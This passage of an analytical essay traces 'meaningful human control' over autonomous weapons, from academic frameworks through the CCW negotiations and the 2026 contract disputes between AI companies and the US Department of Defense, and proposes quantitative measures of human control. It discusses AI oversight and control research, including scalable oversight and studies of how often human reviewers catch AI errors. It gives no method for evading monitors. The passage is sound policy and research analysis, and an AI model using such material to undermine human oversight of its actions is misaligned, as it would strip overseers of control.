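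Another objection is about whose reasons count. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) tried to resolve an ambiguity in the Delft framework by arguing, according to Baum and colleagues, that a system should track the reasons people really have, whether or not those reasons move them. But some of those reasons may apply to everybody. If an agent protects a confidential manuscript because anyone ought to, its behaviour doesn't identify the professor as the person in control. Baum and colleagues reply that the duty enters the agenda through her role at her institution, which makes it hers. This reply works for a secretary with one employer, but as they admit, it limits the theory to cases with such an employer, and many people may share control over a weapon.

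### Levels of control that depend on the weapon

Daniele Amoroso, a lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of science and technology, proposed an approach that, unlike tracking and tracing, usually requires a person to judge the particular attack. Their paper *Filling the Empty Box* (2019) starts with three jobs for that person. As a *fail-safe*, the person stops a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians. As a bearer of accountability, the person can be held legally responsible if the weapon breaks the law. As a *moral agent*, the person makes the decision to use force, even if the weapon never malfunctions, because Amoroso and Tamburrini believe that leaving this decision to a machine denies the victim's dignity.

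Amoroso and Tamburrini (2020), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control*, then asked how much control these jobs require, and concluded that no single answer suits every weapon. They criticised three uniform policies. Confining a weapon to a fixed area and time works for targets that people have already located, but civilians may enter the area while a drone is circling. Forbidding all autonomy in choosing and attacking targets would outlaw systems that shoot down rockets. Requiring only supervision invites automation bias, and gives people little control when a weapon acts faster than its supervisor can.

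Their alternative adapts a five-level scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. The first two levels are the default, and governments would have to agree on any exceptions.

| Level | What the person does | When Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| 2 | Chooses among targets that software suggests | By default |
| 3 | Approves a target that software has selected | For targets people chose during planning, or in structured settings without civilians |
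| 4 | Watches and can abort the attack | For purely defensive systems, such as Israel's Iron Dome |
| 5 | Sets the mission and takes no further part | None of their 2019 exceptions extends this far |

The exceptions depend on the weapon's mission, where it operates and how it works. A weapon that circles, learns or moves in a swarm needs more control because its behaviour is harder to predict. These rules give a clearer answer for the Harpy than Roff and Moyes's four elements did. It searches for radars at level 5, but its hours of circling suggest it needs level 1 or 2. A treaty with these rules would therefore forbid its normal use, so governments that own Harpys would have a reason to object.

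The levels specify who acts but not how well. A person who presses "fire" whenever a light comes on could qualify for level 3. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore also wanted training against automation bias, and weapons that explain their choices in terms an operator understands. They conceded that engineers didn't yet know how to make the more advanced AI-based weapons produce good enough explanations.

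Amoroso and Tamburrini suggested that governments tell one another which weapons they want to exempt from the default and why. But a drone like the Altius can switch between levels 3 and 5, so other governments would need a way to check what they were told. Amoroso and Tamburrini considered such verification crucial but did not work out how to do it.

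## Human control in arms talks and AI companies' military contracts, 2017–2026

Governments in Geneva never adopted a scale like Amoroso and Tamburrini's. After 2016 they looked for a sentence about human control that every government could accept, and they dropped the word "meaningful" in the process. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of Defense fought over a similar question in a contract.

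### From "involvement" to "control and human judgment"

The CCW's December 2016 review conference set up the Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, including one that people must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons because accountability can't pass to machines. None of the principles contains the phrase "meaningful human control".

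A 2020 study by Boulanin and colleagues for SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross moved the discussion from which adjective should describe human control to specific measures, such as limits on a weapon's targets, area and running time. Later drafts from the UN group of governmental experts list much the same measures. The United States kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it revised its directive on autonomous weapons in January 2023. The revised directive also required AI in weapons to follow the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI, which include reliability and traceability.

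Later in 2023, governments told the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) describes how the Dutch chair then revised a "rolling text" from session to session.

The July 2024 draft called for "context-appropriate human involvement and judgement". Article 36, the group that coined "meaningful human control", treated the two expressions as equivalent in its *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024). This fits its 2016 statement that other adjectives would do nearly as well as "meaningful". The group was more interested in a sentence in the draft that extended the definition of an autonomous weapon to systems that need "only nominal human input after activation". Under that definition, a weapon whose operator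 presses "fire" whenever a light comes on would have counted as autonomous. Article 36 welcomed the sentence as a way to close a loophole.

The sentence does not appear in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of 18 December 2025. That draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists ways for governments to ensure it:

- A person assesses the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command.
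- Those responsible limit the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements the weapon can undertake by itself.
- The weapon can't significantly change the parameters of its mission without human intervention, including through machine learning in the field.
- People can deactivate the weapon in time, or it can destroy or deactivate itself.
- The weapon operates inside a defined perimeter and only against military objects.

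Engineers and commanders could act on every item in the list, unlike the word "meaningful", but the list contains no numbers. The commander in the invented Harpy launch limited the targets to radars, the duration to six hours and the area to 400 square kilometres. A commander who allowed sixty hours over 4,000 square kilometres would have set limits too. The draft also requires that the people responsible be able to anticipate and control the effects adequately. The longer search might fail that test, but two governments could disagree about whether it does and both cite the text. The Red Cross committee conceded at the September 2026 session that the measures set no thresholds for area or time.

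### An argument about word order

At the group's last session, which began on 31 August 2026, the chair proposed changing "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment", and delegates spent much of a day on the proposal. The positions below come from an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

| Wording | Who preferred it | Main reason |
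|---|---|---|
| Human judgment and control | Norway, Pakistan, Canada, Greece, Panama | The adjective covers both nouns, so control has to be human |
| Control and human judgment | Israel, Britain, Japan | The older order suggests that a person must control the weapon continuously, or leaves out other kinds of control |

Israel said people can exercise judgment through a system's design, its settings and mission planning, without supervising it throughout. Britain argued that human mechanisms are only part of the controls that keep an army within the law. Pakistan replied that people set every limit on area, time and targets, and that "control" alone might suggest a machine could control itself. Norway, Canada and Greece were willing to accept the new order if the rest of the passage made the human role clear.

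The disagreement behind the word order was about when people had to exercise judgment. The chair's proposal let people control a weapon "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from the anticipated effects that the attack would comply with the law. Norway objected that this made a judgment before activation sound sufficient. If a commander approves an attack on a radar at noon and the radar is beside a clinic at four o'clock, the noon judgment is out of date. Ireland therefore wanted people to keep the capacity to act on their judgment throughout the weapon's operation.

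Singapore thought this impossible for air defence, because missiles arrive within seconds and nobody has time to intervene meaningfully. Norway answered that its version did not demand constant control, but that somebody must be able to apply a new judgment to the weapon whenever the law requires one. This is a good answer for air defence, but it leaves open how a commander without a live picture of the area would learn that a new judgment was necessary.

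Pakistan also distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is the ability to act. A diligent commander might still have no way to stop the weapon. Researchers could test capacity by sending a stop order during a trial and timing the response, and would learn much more about it that way than by reading the commander's paperwork.

Delegates also disagreed about whether the measures were obligatory. Israel wanted governments to take them "where appropriate", and Canada did not consider them cumulative duties. Bangladesh worried that words such as "can limit" would make the safeguards optional, and the Red Cross committee regarded the whole list as a minimum. Norway and Nigeria asked the chair to restore the limit on the number of engagements, which the latest proposal omitted. Norway called it a very practical limit, since a weapon that needs new authorisation after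 three strikes can't carry out thirty on a single approval.

By the evening it was adopted, the text referred to "control and human judgment". Another United Nations transcript records Türkiye's statement that it understood these words to create no legal standard beyond the existing law of war and not to require constant direct control. A government that already believes its weapons are lawful could therefore accept the wording without changing anything.

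*Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, a Just Security analysis, offers some support for the broader view of control. It divides human judgment among the developers who choose the training data, the commanders who set the limits and the operators who can terminate an attack, and suggests that operators in some ways have the least control of the three. But it also calls for governments to specify who makes each judgment and when. Otherwise, when control is spread over a weapon's whole life, each person can easily assume that somebody else exercised it.

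### What the September report kept

The group adopted its report at the end of the session, after stopping the clock to stay within its mandate. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomed the report's definition, its restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with the law, and its statement that compliance requires human control and judgment. It also blamed Russia, the United States and others for weakening the text. The final version applies only to the law of war, not to all international law, and omits ethical considerations and references to design and development.

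In September, governments also removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), from January, had complained that the chair had deleted such a requirement and asked for it back. It was back by July, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which urged governments to keep it.

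This was probably the most serious loss for anyone who wanted to measure human control. Testers can count how often a weapon does what its operator predicted, or how many strikes investigators can trace to a decision. Governments would still have had to set a threshold for reliability, but they would at least have agreed on something to count. Two of the deleted ideas, reliability and traceability, are among the Pentagon's own principles for AI, so they can't have been deleted simply because armed forces find them meaningless.

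The Red Cross committee had wanted two further rules. One would have banned autonomous weapons that target people. The other would have limited all other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. To illustrate the second rule, the committee gave the example of a civilian bus that soldiers use for a while and then give back. A weapon that received the bus as a target in the morning might strike it in the afternoon with only civilians on board. A tank is much less likely to become a civilian object. The second rule is also unusually easy to check, because an inspector can compare it with a weapon's list of targets.

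The report defines a lethal autonomous weapon by what it is "capable of" doing without an operator's intervention. Anduril's Altius would presumably qualify even when an operator makes the final decision, because it can carry out a mission alone. Applying this definition doesn't require inspecting a setting that the owner can change in a second. But a weapon under close human control can also meet it, so the definition alone isn't enough to determine what governments should forbid.

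Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026) argues that the definition may also be too broad. Earlier drafts covered only components "functionally integrated" with a weapon, while the final one covers components "operating together". If any of several sensors in a network might supply the data for a strike, equipment that is not a weapon could become part of one because it might contribute. The chair thought the two phrases meant the same thing.

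The chair settled one of the borderline cases from the start of the debate. Before adoption, he recorded that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves identified, such as a particular formation. If they give the weapon only a category, such as tanks, and it chooses which tanks to hit, it is autonomous. The swarm sent against one formation of tanks would become an autonomous weapon no later than when it started hunting for other tanks in the area. To apply this rule, an investigator would still need to know which tanks belonged to the original formation.

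The United Nations disarmament office, UNODA, lists four workshops that UNIDIR ran during the session, in which delegates worked through realistic uses of autonomous weapons and the legal questions they raised. If forty delegates had each recorded whether a given launch had enough human control, the organisers could have counted how often they agreed under the old wording and under the new. The workshops were for discussion, and nobody seems to have planned such a count. UNODA also lists an event, organised by PEACEMOMO and Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, whose title refers to "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

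### The Seventh Review Conference

Support for a treaty grew while the draft text became weaker. At the end of 2025, Automated Decision Research counted 46 states in favour of negotiating from the draft. By September 2026 it counted 76, of which 70 were CCW members. These states had endorsed versions from before the final cuts. On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

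The vote could not bind the CCW, where the United States or Russia could block a decision alone. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, had proposed 15 days of negotiation in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol at the end. A protocol would bind the states that joined it. A group of seven countries from several regions had wanted 25 days and a draft in 2027.

The conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November and ran into the early hours of the 21st. Løvold describes how the proposal was weakened overnight. The "protocol" became an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, delegates were considering whether to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, both phrases had been removed, and the group was to "elaborate" an instrument instead.

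The result is a mandate for 2027 and 2028 that leaves undecided whether the instrument will be binding. According to Jurist, the United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the law of war already covers autonomous weapons. Jurist gives the campaigners' count as 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one, while Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts all 98 as supporters in its headline. Either way, most of the CCW's 128 members were not blocking a binding instrument.

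Switzerland, which presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The Red Cross committee regretted that governments had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate for a treaty. Max Tegmark, who had helped write the 2015 research agenda, called it an "empty agreement". The Swiss view is defensible because the group now has to write an instrument rather than only list elements for one. But Russia and the United States keep their veto over the text and its legal form, so the new task doesn't make a binding rule much more likely.

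The original phrase remained in use outside the negotiating text. During the conference the ICRC published an appeal to "preserve meaningful human control over use of force", and it repeated the phrase in its response to the outcome. Human Rights Watch had said in its January statement that the substance mattered more than the term. Its main objection to the draft was that a weapon without such control would not automatically be illegal.

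### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

Earlier in 2026, the US Department of Defense had taken a position similar to Russia's argument in Geneva that existing law is enough. It wanted the right to use Anthropic's AI model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic, which had held a contract with the department worth up to $200 million since July 2025, insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company until 27 February to concede.

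Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused the day before the deadline. The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, had said that it did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, but that it would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. The two sides therefore disagreed less about what the department would do with Claude than about who could rule out particular uses. A contract clause is harder to change than a promise about present plans, which barely constrains the department and can change with the next secretary, but it also gives a private supplier a say in how an elected government fights.

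On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would keep it out of defence work. Anthropic sued in two courts in March. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the measures before her, finding that the company was likely to show that the government had punished it for speaking publicly. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a separate law while it considered the case, which left Anthropic shut out of defence contracts. Both decisions concerned the government's powers and the company's rights, and neither addressed whether Claude could safely select a target.

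Anthropic's objection to fully autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. Amodei wrote that the best AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", but also that such weapons might be critical for national defence, and he offered to work with the department to make the systems more reliable. The offer suggests that he did not object on principle. His statement leaves open the use of software that performs well enough, whereas Article 36's objection applied even to the best software.

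A claim about reliability can be tested. Suppose researchers show a model 1,000 recorded scenes from a test range, 50 of which contain a bus that looks like a missile launcher. If the model attacks 20 of the buses and trained crews attack five, Anthropic is right about that model and that task. If the model attacks two, the company needs another argument or a harder test, perhaps with an enemy who disguises launchers as buses. Anthropic's statement gave no such figures, and no error rate at which the company would drop its objection. In Suryana and colleagues' driving experiment, limiting the length of GPT-4.1's explanation changed its decisions. That result supports the general worry, but the experiment tested an older model on a different task.

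The department gave no figures either. It didn't need them, because it was arguing about who should have the authority to decide whether to use the weapon, and even perfect test results wouldn't settle that.

Amodei also argued that autonomous weapons could not be relied on to exercise the judgment of professional troops and needed guardrails that did not yet exist. This argument is closer to the campaigners' case. Researchers could test part of it by comparing a model's decisions with those of officers. Better software could replace some of the guardrails if they only have to catch mistakes, but not if they have to ensure that a person answers for each attack.

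### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department on the day Anthropic's deadline expired. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement reflected the principle of "human responsibility for the use of force", including for autonomous weapons. The clause OpenAI published is narrower. The department may use the system for all lawful purposes, but the system may not independently direct autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

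How much the clause forbids depends on what those rules require. The 2023 directive, which the contract cites, requires appropriate human judgment but not a person in the loop. If senior officials approve a drone that chooses its own targets within an area set by a commander, they could say that it satisfies department policy and that the clause doesn't apply. Anthropic's exception would have ruled out the same drone. "Responsibility" is also an easier requirement to meet than "control", since a commander can be responsible for a weapon they cannot stop.

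The contract repeats the directive's requirement for rigorous testing in realistic conditions before the department uses AI in such weapons. This technical requirement gives OpenAI something on reliability that Anthropic also wanted. OpenAI also said that the contract held the department to the policies in force at signing, even if those policies later changed. This has mattered more since the presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the directive.

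OpenAI also runs its model only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones, and argued that this made fully autonomous weapons impracticable. An outsider could more easily check where the software runs than whether a commander's judgment was appropriate. The limit is an obstacle for drones that lose their radio link, as many do when an enemy jams the signal, but less of one for drones that stay connected, because a model in a distant data centre could choose the target and send them the coordinates.

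## Why meaningful human control did not become a technical research programme

OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed on a clause about human control without saying how to measure it, and so did the governments in Geneva. People who took relevant measurements, such as the share of errors a reviewer catches, mostly didn't call their subject "meaningful human control".

| Case | Who controls? | What do they control? | Which failure do people fear? | What do they measure? | Who is the work for? |
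|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36's papers, 2013–2016 | Commanders and operators | Individual attacks | Somebody presses "fire" without understanding | Nothing, though smaller areas and shorter times count as more control | Governments |
| The 2015 research agenda | Builders and operators | An AI system that is already running | A mistake nobody can correct | Nothing | AI researchers |
| Roff and Moyes | Commanders at the tactical level | Attacks, and the design of weapons | An attack nobody judged or will answer for | The capacities of weapons, but not control | Governments |
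| Christiano's project and scalable oversight | A person who sees a few decisions, and software that predicts the rest | The decisions of AI systems | Wrong predictions, or work too complex to judge | How often judges and trained systems are right | AI researchers |
| Studies of approval | Reviewers, cadets, users of coding agents | Single actions or recommendations | Errors that the reviewer lets through | The share of errors stopped | AI researchers, armed forces, a software company |
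| Tracking and tracing | Designers, users and others with relevant reasons | How a system responds to those reasons | Harm for which nobody is responsible | Reaction times, ratings, changed decisions | Philosophers and engineers |
| Arms talks and contracts, 2017–2026 | Commanders, and in one case a supplier | The use of weapons and AI models | Unlawful attacks, unreliable models | Nothing the parties agreed on | Governments and companies |

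Work written for researchers usually includes a measurement, and work written for governments almost never does. The exception is the 2015 agenda, which was written for researchers but proposed no measure. We can't conclude from seven cases that the audience caused the difference, because people who like measuring things already tend to write for researchers.

None of the agendas, grant summaries or papers records a decision against using the phrase. Any explanation of what happened to it is therefore an inference from what people wrote and funded, and several could be partly true.

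### An open phrase and a diplomatic audience

Article 36 left the phrase "meaningful human control" open on purpose, and it is hard to test something that diplomats are still defining. In a 2024 interview with the Carnegie Council, an ethics organisation, Roff recalled that Moyes had coined the phrase but "did not put a lot of conceptual meat behind it".

People still disagree about what meaningful human control requires. Roff said in the interview that the concept had never required a human in the loop. But *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) defines it as a supervisory relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system's actions and can intervene, and proposes replacing "control" with "command". The similarly titled *Meaningful human command* (2023) calls the phrase "meaningful human control" contentious and explores directives that commanders would prepare before deployment. *Regulating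 human control over autonomous systems* (2020) quotes an American argument that an operator could have meaningful control over every aspect of a weapon and still exercise little judgment by "reflexively pressing a button", whereas Article 36 had used the fire button to illustrate a lack of control.

Computer scientists often work on vague ideas. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues listed fairness and transparency among the emerging themes in machine learning, although neither word had an agreed definition. Researchers picked narrow definitions, argued about them and ran experiments. They could have done the same with meaningful human control, and a few eventually did.

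The money for the weapons project went to Roff and Article 36, who wrote for diplomats. That may explain why the project ran no experiments, but it can't explain why the researchers who took up Christiano's problem dropped the phrase "meaningful human control". Christiano was a technical researcher, and he had used the phrase in his project summary for the Future of Life Institute. Even the weapons project had technical connections, since its proposal, as Kumar reported it, promised to involve computer scientists and roboticists, and Roff had studied robotics and the mathematics of AI.

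The funders' interests may have mattered more. In *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), Open Philanthropy listed transparency, robustness to new situations, well-calibrated uncertainty and general forecasting as especially promising research directions, though with low confidence. It also saw value in early work on how AI systems learn what people want. Control of weapons was among the funded topics but not among these directions. Roff's and Christiano's grants totalled $186,918, less than 3% of the round.

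### Secret data and the wish for a ban

Secrecy may have kept researchers away. Roff and Moyes wrote that national security and commercial confidentiality limited public discussion of how to design these weapons. Testing real weapons is also difficult, even for people with access to them. Roff told the Carnegie Council that the Pentagon was short of qualified testers and of time on test ranges.

Secrecy makes it hard to apply results to a particular missile, but it doesn't stop researchers from starting. Roff compiled a database of 284 weapons from public sources, and much of the relevant research doesn't require a weapon. Horowitz and Kahn studied automation bias with pictures of aircraft. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023), by van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues in the Netherlands, describes an experiment in which eight soldiers walked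 on a treadmill through a virtual town after an explosion. They were accompanied by a virtual, unarmed, dog-shaped robot with the abilities the researchers expected such machines to have in about eight years.

Campaigners may also have had a reason to avoid technical research. If they wanted governments to prohibit autonomous weapons, a good test of human control was risky, because some weapons might pass it. The work of Van Diggelen and colleagues for the Dutch defence ministry suggests that this worry would have been reasonable. They object that banning a technology "also excludes its potential benefits, which could be immoral in itself", and would instead restrict where a weapon may act autonomously, for example by allowing armed ground robots on open battlefields but not in cities. CISAC's *Fellowship Spotlight* says Anna-Katharina Ferl studies how competing interpretations of "meaningful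 human control" shape the debate, and the title of her article mentions the "(De-) Legitimisation of Future Warfare".

The claim that campaigners avoided research for this reason is still only an inference, and there is evidence against it. In 2013, Article 36 asked governments for data on which civilian objects match the target profiles of their weapons. It also joined Roff's project, and its announcement of the grant mentioned, without criticism, the institute's call for research on how to maintain control. A test might have helped the campaign by showing that certain weapons fail, but it would have added little for weapons that campaigners already thought incapable of passing. UNA-UK (2022), a British campaigning charity, wrote that some of the coming weapons do not allow meaningful human control. In any case, campaigners had no power over what computer scientists chose to study.

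### The accident-only scope of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the 2016 paper that introduced the term "scalable oversight", is about accidents, which Amodei and colleagues defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that may result from poor design. Near the end, they listed related subjects outside that scope. One was "abuse", meaning the use of machine learning to attack or harm people, for which they cited only the July 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons. A footnote gives the example of a criminal who trains a "smart hacker" to break into a website. They considered research on abuse urgent and promising but proposed no experiments on it.

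Amodei and colleagues define an accident by comparing what a system does with what its designer had in mind. This works well if the designer and the operator mean well, but it leaves out a commander who deliberately destroys a bus full of civilians. The paper doesn't state that operators always mean well. That assumption is inferred from the definition, but it fits the paper's five problems, none of which concerns an operator with bad aims.

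An earlier agenda, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, excluded most weapons for a different reason. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) looked for neglected problems that would arise with systems more intelligent than humans. They thought existing methods for checking programs could ensure that a "smart" military drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but that an AI general running a whole war would be a different problem because it could invent strategies nobody had foreseen. They left out program checking because it was already a busy field. They warned that people with total control over a superintelligent system would pose a moral hazard "of extraordinary proportions", but largely set aside the ethical questions this raised.

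The accident-only scope explains why AI safety researchers neglected unlawful orders and accountability, but not why they ignored weapons that malfunction, since malfunctions are accidents too. Amodei and colleagues even discussed having a person check a learning system's dangerous actions, and saw that the system might take too many of them, or act too fast, for people to judge. Missile defence crews have the same problem.

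### The same work under other names

Much of the technical work did go ahead. The Future of Life Institute described Christiano's project as research on how people can use AI systems to evaluate more advanced ones, which fairly describes scalable oversight in 2026. Saunders and colleagues measured "human intervention" in Atari games. Christiano seems to have been deliberately breaking the idea into parts, since his essay on Arbital offers the counterfactual loop partly as a thought experiment to identify which aspects of human control matter most.

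This explanation is well supported, but it doesn't show why researchers preferred the other names. One possible reason, again an inference, is that "scalable oversight" names the difficulty, while "meaningful human control" names the result people want. A method that works equally well with half as much human attention is clearly progress on scale, but it is less clear whether it makes control more meaningful.

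The new vocabulary isn't settled either. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* argues that people often conflate oversight with control, and that this makes it harder to design and evaluate systems that should stay under meaningful human supervision.

The restriction to accidents and the move to other names are probably the main reasons. The concept's vagueness and its diplomatic audience explain why Article 36 and Roff didn't formulate a technical problem themselves. Secrecy seems the weakest explanation, because so many researchers managed without secret data.

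### A measure of human influence

Douer and Meyer, two engineers at Tel Aviv University, produced a technical version of meaningful human control in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018). They complained that designers had no measure of such control, and started from the premise that it requires people to have some causal responsibility for what happens.

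They considered a weapon whose software classifies each object as a target or not, after which an operator decides whether to attack. Call the software's classification Y and the final action Z. The operator's share of responsibility is

H(Z | Y) / H(Z).

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain event has an entropy of zero. The top of the fraction is the uncertainty about the action once we know what the software recommended. The bottom is the uncertainty about the action without knowing the recommendation.

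Suppose the software classifies half of all objects as targets. An operator who always follows the software, like the person at the fire button, scores 0 because the classification determines the action. An operator who overrules it in one case in 100, equally often in each direction, scores 0.08, and one who overrules it in one case in ten scores 0.47.

Douer and Meyer concluded that people's share of responsibility is often low even when they perform major functions, so a policy of keeping humans in the loop can be misleading. Their model gives the same score whether the operator must approve an attack or can only stop it, as long as the resulting decisions are the same.

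The measure captures how much the person influences the outcome, not whether that influence does any good. An operator who ignores the software and tosses a coin gets a perfect score of 1, so researchers would need to report the measure together with the share of errors the person catches. It also assumes that conditions stay the same and leaves out time, which matters a great deal for a weapon that searches for hours.

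Van Diggelen and colleagues proposed three measures for laboratory tests: how much control people feel they have; whether they had the expertise, time and awareness to make the right decision; and whether, looking back, they find the team's behaviour ethically acceptable. In the trial with the robot dog, soldiers said they felt less in control when they didn't know what it was doing out of sight. Some also didn't want control to require approving many of its actions.

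People can avoid constant approvals by making decisions in advance. Van Diggelen and colleagues call this prior control, and say it requires people to predict the situation "with sufficient accuracy". They didn't measure how that accuracy declines with time.

### Turning area and time into a test

Such a test could start from Roff and Moyes's earlier claim that a commander will probably be less able to predict outcomes when a weapon operates in a more complex environment, over a wider area and for a longer time. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) similarly relates control over a projectile to the time between decision and outcome, and to the uncertainties in between.

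To put numbers on this, count the changes that would matter to the commander's decision, such as a bus entering the search area or a radar moving beside a clinic. Suppose they occur at an average rate of λ per square kilometre per hour. If the weapon searches an area A for a time T, the expected number of changes is λAT. Now divide the search into *n* tiny pieces of area and time, each with a chance λAT/*n* of containing a change. The chance that none of them does is (1 − λAT/*n*)ⁿ, and as the pieces get smaller this approaches

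exp(−λAT).

With an invented rate of λ = 0.01, or one relevant change per hour in every 100 square kilometres, the results are:

| Area | Time | Expected changes | Chance that nothing has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km² | 2 hours | 0.1 | 90% |
| 60 km² | 10 minutes | 0.1 | 90% |
| 20 km² | 3 hours | 0.6 | 55% |
| 50 km² | 10 hours | 5 | 0.7% |

The first two rows show how a short search of a large area compares with a long search of a small one, which Article 36's rule could not do. On these assumptions, area and time matter only through their product. The rate at which the surroundings change matters just as much. In the invented Harpy launch, which covered 400 square kilometres for six hours, the expected number of changes at the assumed rate is 24, and the chance that nothing changes is practically zero. Over an empty stretch of ocean with a thousandth of that rate, the chance that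 nothing changes during the same launch is 98%.

The formula depends on several assumptions, and some of them are doubtful:

- Changes happen independently and at a steady rate. In reality they cluster, as when a column of refugees arrives or a school closes for the day. For the same average number of changes, clustering raises the chance that nothing happens, but makes things worse when something does.
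- The enemy doesn't react. An army that knows a radar-hunting drone is overhead may move its radars next to houses because of it.
- The commander's picture was correct at launch. If it was right only 80% of the time, the 90% in the first row falls to 72%. If it was an hour old, the calculation should use three hours instead of two.
- Nobody updates the picture or recalls the weapon during the search.

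A change also doesn't have to cause harm, since the weapon may never come near the bus. The formula estimates how long the information behind a decision stays valid, which is only one part of control.

Researchers could estimate λ by filming a place and counting the relevant changes. If they counted ten in 50 hours of filming over 20 square kilometres, the estimate would be 0.01. With so few changes, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.005 and 0.018, and the 90% in the first row could be between 83% and 95%.

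A simulator study could then test whether commanders' predictions fail in the way the formula suggests. Suppose 40 officers each plan 20 launches, half with a small search and half with a large one. Before each launch, an officer reads a briefing, lists what the weapon will strike and says how confident they are. The researchers run the simulation and record:

1. how often the list was right
2. whether officers who say they are 90% sure are right about 90% of the time
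3. how many protected objects the weapon struck
4. how many genuine targets it missed, since a very tight limit could make it useless.

If officers predicted large searches as accurately as small ones, Roff and Moyes would be wrong about that weapon and that task. If the officers predicted only 60% of the small searches correctly, although nothing had changed in 90% of them, changing surroundings couldn't be the main problem. The officers would probably have misunderstood the weapon or had a poor briefing, and a shorter time limit wouldn't help much. Researchers could compare a shorter time limit with a better briefing, a live video feed or a stop button. This comparison would satisfy all four parts of the test for a technical problem.

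In 2024 Roff was pessimistic about experiments on how people think alongside such systems. She told the Carnegie Council that there are no benchmarks for human cognition, and that if anyone had run such tests, the tests were caricatures. The simulator study avoids some of this difficulty because it scores officers' predictions without requiring a theory of how they make them. It also fits two of her suggestions. She preferred confidence based on measured failure rates to talk of "trust", and she asked what limits on distance and time are appropriate and how much the context may change.

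### What no number settles

Nobody can calculate the right threshold. A 90% chance that nothing has changed may be acceptable when the most likely change is the arrival of a second warship, but not when it is the arrival of a school bus. Governments could use a curve showing how predictions decline to compare thresholds, but they would still have to choose one.

People who object on grounds of dignity would still object to a weapon that was 99.9% accurate, because they believe a machine should never decide to kill a person.

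A good score in the simulator can't make an attack lawful either, because a commander who wants to hit the bus and correctly predicts that the weapon will hit it also scores very well.

Schwarz argues in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* that AI-supported targeting systems limit what people can perceive, understand and find time to consider, and so shape their moral reasoning. Her examples include a US Army programme that aimed to find, identify and engage targets three times faster than crews could manually. If she is right, officers might get better at predicting the weapon partly by coming to see the battlefield as its software represents it, so their scores would rise while their independent judgement declined. Researchers could look for this by asking officers to judge some scenes without the software, before and after months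 of using it, but someone would still have to decide which judgements were good.

### Whether anything was lost

Arguably, nothing was lost, because the two fields had different problems. Each field excluded the other's central case. Soares and Fallenstein set aside the drone that follows rules, and van Diggelen and colleagues set aside artificial general intelligence. A commander usually knows what a lawful target is but lacks time or a current picture of the area. Someone supervising a system much more intelligent than they are might not recognise a bad plan even with a month to study it. A live video feed helps the commander but does little for the supervisor. The 2015 agenda confusingly used one phrase for both problems. A military name might also have put off researchers, since Roff observed that many engineers at the big technology companies don't want to work on military projects.

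This argument is persuasive for very capable systems but weaker for ordinary software that acts on a person's approval, where the problems overlap. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands, for instance, measured something close to the fire-button problem. A shared research programme might have produced such figures sooner, although psychologists were studying automation bias without one.

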